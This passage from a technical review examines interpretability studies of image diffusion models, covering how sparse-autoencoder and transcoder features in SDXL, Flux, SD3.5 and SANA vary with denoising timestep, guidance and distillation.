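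So a block mostly uses the same features from step to step, but the features differ in when they can affect the picture. The team added features during a 25-step SDXL generation, either from a chosen step to the end or only within a five-step window. Starting later preserved more of the original image. In the five-step tests, up.0.1 features began to have an effect later than down.2.1 features did. This is the right kind of comparison because it varies block and time separately, and both matter. The published evidence is example pictures for seven features, such as a tiger texture on a pirate's face, so it doesn't show how large or how regular the delay is.

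The strength of steering is also hard to compare between SDXL-Turbo and SDXL. SDXL normally uses classifier-free guidance, which runs the network once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+\omega\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing).$$

Here $\epsilon_c$ is the prediction with the prompt, $\epsilon_\varnothing$ the one without, and $\omega$ the guidance strength. Suppose a feature shifts a prediction by $\delta$, and $\omega=7$. The shift in the final prediction depends on where the feature goes:

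| Feature added to | Shift in the final prediction |
|---|---|
| Both passes | $\delta$ |
| Only the pass with the prompt | $7\delta$ |
| The pass with the prompt, and subtracted from the other | $13\delta$ |

This simple calculation assumes that the feature has the same effect in both passes, but it matches what Surkov and colleagues saw. When they added the tiger texture to both passes, it was invisible, even at twice the strength that worked in the other two cases. Subtracting it from the pass without the prompt gave the best result. SDXL-Turbo doesn't use guidance by default, so the same nominal strength can produce very different effective strengths in the two models.

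### Denoising time in Flux and SD3.5

Flux also changes during denoising, most clearly in how much it uses the prompt. Mazur and colleagues computed attribution graphs for 20 image features at each of FLUX.1-schnell's four steps. For each graph, they calculated the shares of the total contribution that came from the text stream and the image stream. They repeated this on two other models at matching noise levels.

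| Model | Text-stream share, first to last | Connections between streams, first to last |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 89.9% to 5.4% | 14.9% to 2.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 77.9% to 6.1% | 10.7% to 2.2% |
| SD3.5-medium | 91.5% to 36.1% | 21.5% to 12.4% |

In schnell, the image share rose between the first and last step for all 20 features. Part of this rise is inevitable, since the image stream starts as pure noise and has little to contribute at the first step. But a steering test shows that the early use of text matters for the picture. Suppressing the text features for a cat removed the cat from 72.2% of images when done during the first two steps, and from none when done during the last two.

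The shift in SD3.5-medium goes in the same direction but only about halfway, so the prompt seems to influence this model for longer. It is hard to know why, because SD3.5-medium has a different architecture and training, its transcoders are less sparse, and it uses classifier-free guidance. Its graphs also cover only the pass with the prompt.

These results show that a Flux layer can work quite differently at different steps, but they don't show an order from layout to texture, because a text feature can specify either. In schnell, contributions from text features shrink sharply over the steps in the shallow layers and more slowly in the deeper ones. Among the image features at layer 6, colour features are strongest in early steps and line and grid features in late steps, so someone who examined that layer only at the last step might well conclude that it handles lines.

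The timestep also affects how well a sparse dictionary can describe Flux. Mazur and colleagues' text-stream transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active features when they weren't given the timestep as an extra input.

*D-Scope* took the idea of a timestep input from *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025), an autoencoder for diffusion transformers. According to *D-Scope*, *TIDE* found features at several levels, from 3D structure to fine-grained concepts, but this description doesn't assign the levels to particular blocks. *TIDE* is therefore evidence that a diffusion transformer represents both coarse and fine properties, but it doesn't show whether or how the blocks divide that work.

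A fair comparison between SDXL-Turbo and Flux would have to hold the noise level fixed. The block-removal experiments on FLUX.1-dev and SD3.5 skip a block at every step, so they combine its early and late effects. If a block affects layout in early steps and texture in late ones, removing it changes both, and the block looks unspecialized. Removing it for only a few steps at a time would show whether its role changes during denoising. If blocks still did not differ within a narrow range of steps, denoising time would not explain the lack of clear roles.

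### Distillation

SDXL-Turbo started as a copy of SDXL and probably inherited its division of labour among blocks. Distillation might instead have forced the blocks to specialize, because a one-step model has to do in one pass what other models spread over dozens. The main evidence against this is that the style-transfer and fine-tuning experiments described earlier found a similar division in SDXL. Features learned from SDXL-Turbo also steer SDXL, with the same kinds of effect.

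Distillation may have made the division sharper. High explained variance in both SDXL and SDXL-Turbo doesn't rule this out, since two models can use the same features but depend on them to different degrees. One could test this by removing each of the four blocks from both models at the same noise level and comparing the damage. The published ablations cover only SDXL-Turbo.

In Flux, reducing the number of steps seems to change little. The text share falls in nearly the same way in FLUX.1-schnell and FLUX.1-dev at matching noise levels, which agrees with the similar connection counts for layer 12. (FLUX.1-dev is a distilled model too, but its distillation replaces the two passes of guidance with one and doesn't reduce the number of steps.)

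*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from another pair of transformers. SANA-Sprint is a one-step model distilled from SANA, which needs more steps. The researchers trained autoencoders on SANA-Sprint at layer 14, about halfway through, and used single features to change one region of an image, for example to turn a dress red. They scored each edit by how much it improved the match between the region and the description. For comparison, they also added the full difference between the activations of two generations, one with the original prompt and one with the desired change.

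In SANA-Sprint, single features achieved on average 79% of the full difference's improvement. The same features achieved 82% in SANA without retraining. The single-feature edits changed the rest of the picture more in SANA, but so did the full difference, so the cause is probably SANA's longer generation rather than a poor match between the features and the model. Layer 14 therefore seems to represent colours, materials and similar properties similarly before and after distillation.

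This doesn't show whether layer 14 has a distinct role, because the researchers steered only at that layer. But the appendices report two measures for the autoencoders at five depths in SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, and these come closer to measuring what the features depict than the reconstruction figures given earlier.

The table shows two measures for the same type of autoencoder as in the earlier comparison. Coverage is the share of 184 sampled features that were active in at least 64 of 1,000 images. Coherence is the similarity between the image patches that activate a feature most, measured with the vision model DINOv3.

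| Layer | SANA-Sprint, coverage | SANA-Sprint, coherence | Nitro-1-PixArt, coverage | Nitro-1-PixArt, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.5% | 0.202 | 0.5% | 0.245 |
| 8 | 46.7% | 0.219 | 75.5% | 0.206 |
| 14 | 75.0% | 0.227 | 52.2% | 0.239 |
| 20 | 97.8% | 0.221 | 97.8% | 0.248 |
| 26 | 99.5% | 0.246 | 99.5% | 0.223 |

Coverage rises a lot with depth, though not steadily in Nitro-1-PixArt. Coherence hardly changes. (The value for layer 2 of Nitro-1-PixArt comes from a single feature, since 0.5% of 184 is about one.) Coherence only measures how similar a feature's patches are, so a feature for red surfaces and a feature for bicycles could have the same score. These figures therefore show that the dictionaries differ in quality, but we can't tell from them whether layer 2 represents different kinds of things from layer 26.

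This method could be used to answer that question with little extra work. *D-Scope* summarizes each feature's patches as a vector that can be compared with a written description, so one could count how many features at each layer match colours, textures, objects or kinds of scene. Its steering test also covers 100 changes in five groups: colour, material, texture, local appearance, and state or geometry. At layer 14, changing colours and textures was relatively easy, while changing state or geometry, such as opening an umbrella, was harder.

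That result alone is weak evidence about layer 14, because adding one direction at every position of an object is probably a poor way to change its shape at any depth. But if the researchers ran the same test at layers 2, 8, 20 and 26, the method's weakness would affect every layer, so a change in the ranking of the groups between layers would be evidence that the layers have different roles. Running the test on both SANA-Sprint and SANA would also show whether distillation makes such differences larger.
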